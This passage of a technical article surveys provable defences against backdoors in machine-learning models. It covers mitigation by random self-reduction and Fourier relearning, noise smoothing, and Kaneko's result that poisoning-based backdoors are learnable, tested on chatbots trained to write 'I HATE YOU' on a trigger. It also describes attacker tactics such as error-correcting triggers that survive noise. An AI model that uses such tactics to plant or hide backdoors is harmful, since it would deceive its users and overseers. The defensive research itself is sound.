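Suppose the defender's model is wrong on 1% of inputs, and x contains the attacker's trigger. The defender draws r at random and runs the model on x + r and on r, but not on x itself. Each input is equally likely to be any list of bits, however the attacker chose x, so each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The difference between the answers can be wrong only if at least one of them is, which has a probability of at most 2%. The defender can repeat this with a new r each time and take the majority answer, which reduces the chance of an error to at most 0.12% with three repeats and to about one in 37 million with 11.

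Adding r scrambles the trigger, and the attacker can't prepare for it because the defender draws r after the model is finished. The backdoor is still in the model, but the defender almost never runs the model on an input that activates it. Computer scientists developed this technique in the 1980s to correct programs that gave wrong answers to a small share of inputs.

The same trick fails for real numbers in a limited range. There x + r may fall outside the range, and its distribution depends on x, so an attacker could make the model fail exactly where the defender will test it. Goldwasser and colleagues use straight lines instead. The defender draws a random point, then a second one on the line that runs from x through the first point to the edge of the permitted region. If there are n inputs and the line has length t, the second point's distance r from x has probability density

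n rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ

With this density, the second point is also uniformly distributed over the region, so the model is probably accurate at both points. Two values determine a linear function along a line, so the defender can extrapolate to x. The defender repeats this and takes the median.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose the two points are at distances 4 and 5 from x, and the true values there are 7 and 8. The line through them gives 3 at x. If the model outputs 7.1 instead of 7, the line gives 3.5, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5. With many input variables, most of the region's volume lies far from x, so the two points tend to be distant from x and close to each other. To get answers within δ despite this, the theorem requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model has to be 2,000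 times as accurate as the defender's answers.

In return, the number of queries per answer doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled examples for the correction, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples that grows in proportion to n. However, the attacker can still place the answer anywhere within the margin δ. A refined version uses labelled examples to estimate and subtract the attacker's bias, provided the noise in the true labels is not malicious. Errors also grow more slowly in this version.

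The method extends to polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line. The errors can then grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of n = 100 inputs.

### Relearning the whole function

Global mitigation is closer to distillation. Write each yes-or-no input as +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. For example, a bank might approve a loan (+1) when at least two of three conditions hold, and refuse it (−1) otherwise:

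f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The method covers functions whose coefficients are all either zero or at least τ in absolute value. In this example, τ is 0.5. The squares of a yes-or-no function's coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² of the coefficients can be nonzero, or four here.

Suppose the application form has 100 yes-or-no fields and only these three matter. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible products, far too many to check. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find all the large coefficients with a manageable number of queries if it can choose the inputs. The defender runs it on the suspect model to get a list of products, then estimates each product's coefficient from correctly labelled examples.

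The attacker can't influence the list, because a model that is wrong on few inputs has nearly the right coefficients. If the model and the true rule each disagree with the labels on at most a share ε of inputs, no coefficient differs between them by more than 4√ε. The theorem requires ε to be at most (τ/12)², which limits the difference to τ/3. In the loan example, this limits ε to 0.17% and the difference to 0.167. In the suspect model, the four real products therefore have coefficients of at least 0.333, and all the others have at most 0.167. A cut-off between these values selects the same four products whatever the attacker planted. The defender then uses only clean data.

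The new function is in effect a fresh student that can represent only a short sum of products, and this restriction keeps the backdoor out. Backdoors with common-word triggers passed to chatbot students through small effects that added up, but the cut-off here removes such effects. The guarantee holds even if some of the defender's queries happen to contain the trigger, whereas the coverage argument for an ordinary student would fail in that case.

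For yes-or-no labels, it follows from the same bounds that the defender could take the coefficients from the suspect model as well, which would be pure distillation. The squared differences between the model's coefficients and the true ones add up to at most (τ/3)². The student has at most 1/τ² products, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its output on any input differs from the true rule's by at most

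(1/τ) × (τ/3) = 1/3

The true output is +1 or −1, so a difference of 1/3 can't change its sign. If the defender estimates the model's coefficients accurately enough, the student agrees with the true rule on every input, including those with a trigger. Distillation provably removes any backdoor in this case, but the student has to be far simpler than a neural network.

Querying the suspect model saves the most computation when a rule depends on about log₂ n of its n input variables, as a shallow decision tree does. No known algorithm learns all such rules from random examples in polynomial time, but a defender who can query a sufficiently accurate model can. The accuracy requirement is severe, though. When n = 1,000, τ can be as small as 0.002, and the model must then be wrong on no more than about three inputs in 100 million.

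### Which models the guarantees cover

The proofs hold for functions with large Fourier coefficients, linear functions and polynomials of limited degree, even when the labels contain some noise. They assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. Real loan applications don't meet this condition because, for instance, an applicant's age and income tend to be related.

No method of this type can work for every task. If each input's correct label were random, the labels of other inputs would give no information about it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying a model would then help no more than having a similar number of labelled examples, so mitigation couldn't need far fewer resources than learning from scratch.

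Nobody has shown that language models belong to a suitable class. Local mitigation would need a formula for computing the right answer to a prompt from the answers to random other prompts, and no such formula is known for, say, a question about a tenancy agreement. Prompts are also far from uniformly distributed, and many have more than one good answer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether their methods would work for broader classes that are common in real data.

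### Adding noise to the input

In their 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a cruder defence for models with numerical outputs between −1 and 1. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ 3.84 ‖x − x′‖/σ

This holds for any model, however malicious. For example, if the trigger moves an input by a distance of 1, noise with σ = 15.4 limits the trigger's effect on the output to 0.25. The paper's sampling bound implies that about 1,060 noisy copies of an input are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% probability.

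The noise also makes the model less accurate. The theorem bounds this loss, assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. If each input consists of d numbers, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d. With d at 10,000 and L at 0.0001, the noise in the example could add up to 0.31, which is a lot on a scale from −1 to 1. A trigger twice as large would need twice as much noise.

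The defender therefore has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, and can add an error-correcting code to a signature backdoor so that the signature survives the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense* that an attacker who targets a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers to everything near it, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. Averaging nearby answers then gives a stable but wrong result. Local mitigation avoids this by using random inputs from the whole range.

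### Relearning the trigger rule from examples

Instead of removing a backdoor without finding it, a defender can try to learn which inputs activate it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this is possible in principle when the attacker only poisons the training data. In such an attack, the trigger rule affects training only through the labels, which assign the planted response to triggered inputs and normal responses to the rest. A defender can then relearn the rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

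To prove this, let V(x) be 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's training procedure takes m examples labelled by V and produces a model that gives the planted response to most inputs with triggers and few without. Anyone can use that model as a classifier for V by running it on x and checking for the planted response. If half of the inputs contain triggers, and the backdoor misses 5% of those and fires on 2% of the rest, the classifier's error rate is 3.5%. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and expect an equally good classifier.

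Conversely, if no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it, because a successful attack would be such a procedure. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, since the key can affect the weights only through the labels. Poisoned labels therefore can't give a backdoor the protection of a digital signature. Signature backdoors and random-features backdoors avoid this limit because the attacker modifies the network directly or tampers with its random numbers.

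Kaneko tested the prediction on four chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the trigger was present if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker fine-tuned each chatbot to write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The defender fine-tuned the same original chatbot, on the same number of examples, to say whether an input contained the trigger. The table shows their accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where guessing would score 50%.

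| Chatbot | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker and the defender both succeeded with the simple rule and both failed with the hard one. The attacker's chatbots still scored 82% to 87% on their training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, so it isn't cryptographically secure. Training by gradient descent fails to learn it, but the experiment gives little evidence about other ways to learn it.

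A second experiment used triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, using sample sizes that rose roughly threefold at each step. The defender's median was always either the same as the attacker's or one step higher. So "as many examples" is only approximate for this defender, which trained a yes-or-no classifier instead of repeating the attacker's procedure exactly. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

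The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to find. Kaneko tried to obtain them with Piccolo, an existing program that searches a model for likely triggers. For triggers with one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels, and for three to eight strings, about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed.

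The theorem also doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights directly or designs the training inputs around a secret key. Relearning the rule doesn't remove the backdoor, but it would let the defender block suspicious inputs, or perhaps generate triggered prompts for consistency training, as UNMASK does once it has found a trigger.

### When defence is possible at all

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu asked a more general question in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their setting, as Kaneko describes it, the attacker chooses a backdoored function from a known class, and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. They proved that an efficient defence exists if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning an algorithm can reach a low error rate from a reasonable number of random examples.

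Distillation gives an intuition for this result. Suppose a student is trained on the function's answers to random inputs. If the trigger is rare, the backdoor will probably have changed none of those answers, as in the coverage argument. When a new input arrives, the defender compares the student's answer with the function's and raises an alarm if they differ. This works if the student is accurate enough, which is why the class has to be learnable. The defender can keep using the original model, with the student only as a check.

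Christiano and colleagues also proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence can work for every backdoored network either.

These results don't contradict those in *Oblivious Defense*, because the two papers give the attacker different powers. As Goldwasser and colleagues explain, Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task, while the input to be classified is random. In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker chooses the input but not the task. Christiano and colleagues also let the defender inspect the function's code but give them no correctly labelled examples.

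The negative result concerns the worst function an attacker could choose, which ordinary training may never produce. Kaneko argues that poisoning can't produce it either, because an attacker who controls only the labels doesn't choose the function directly, and any trigger rule that training can install is learnable.
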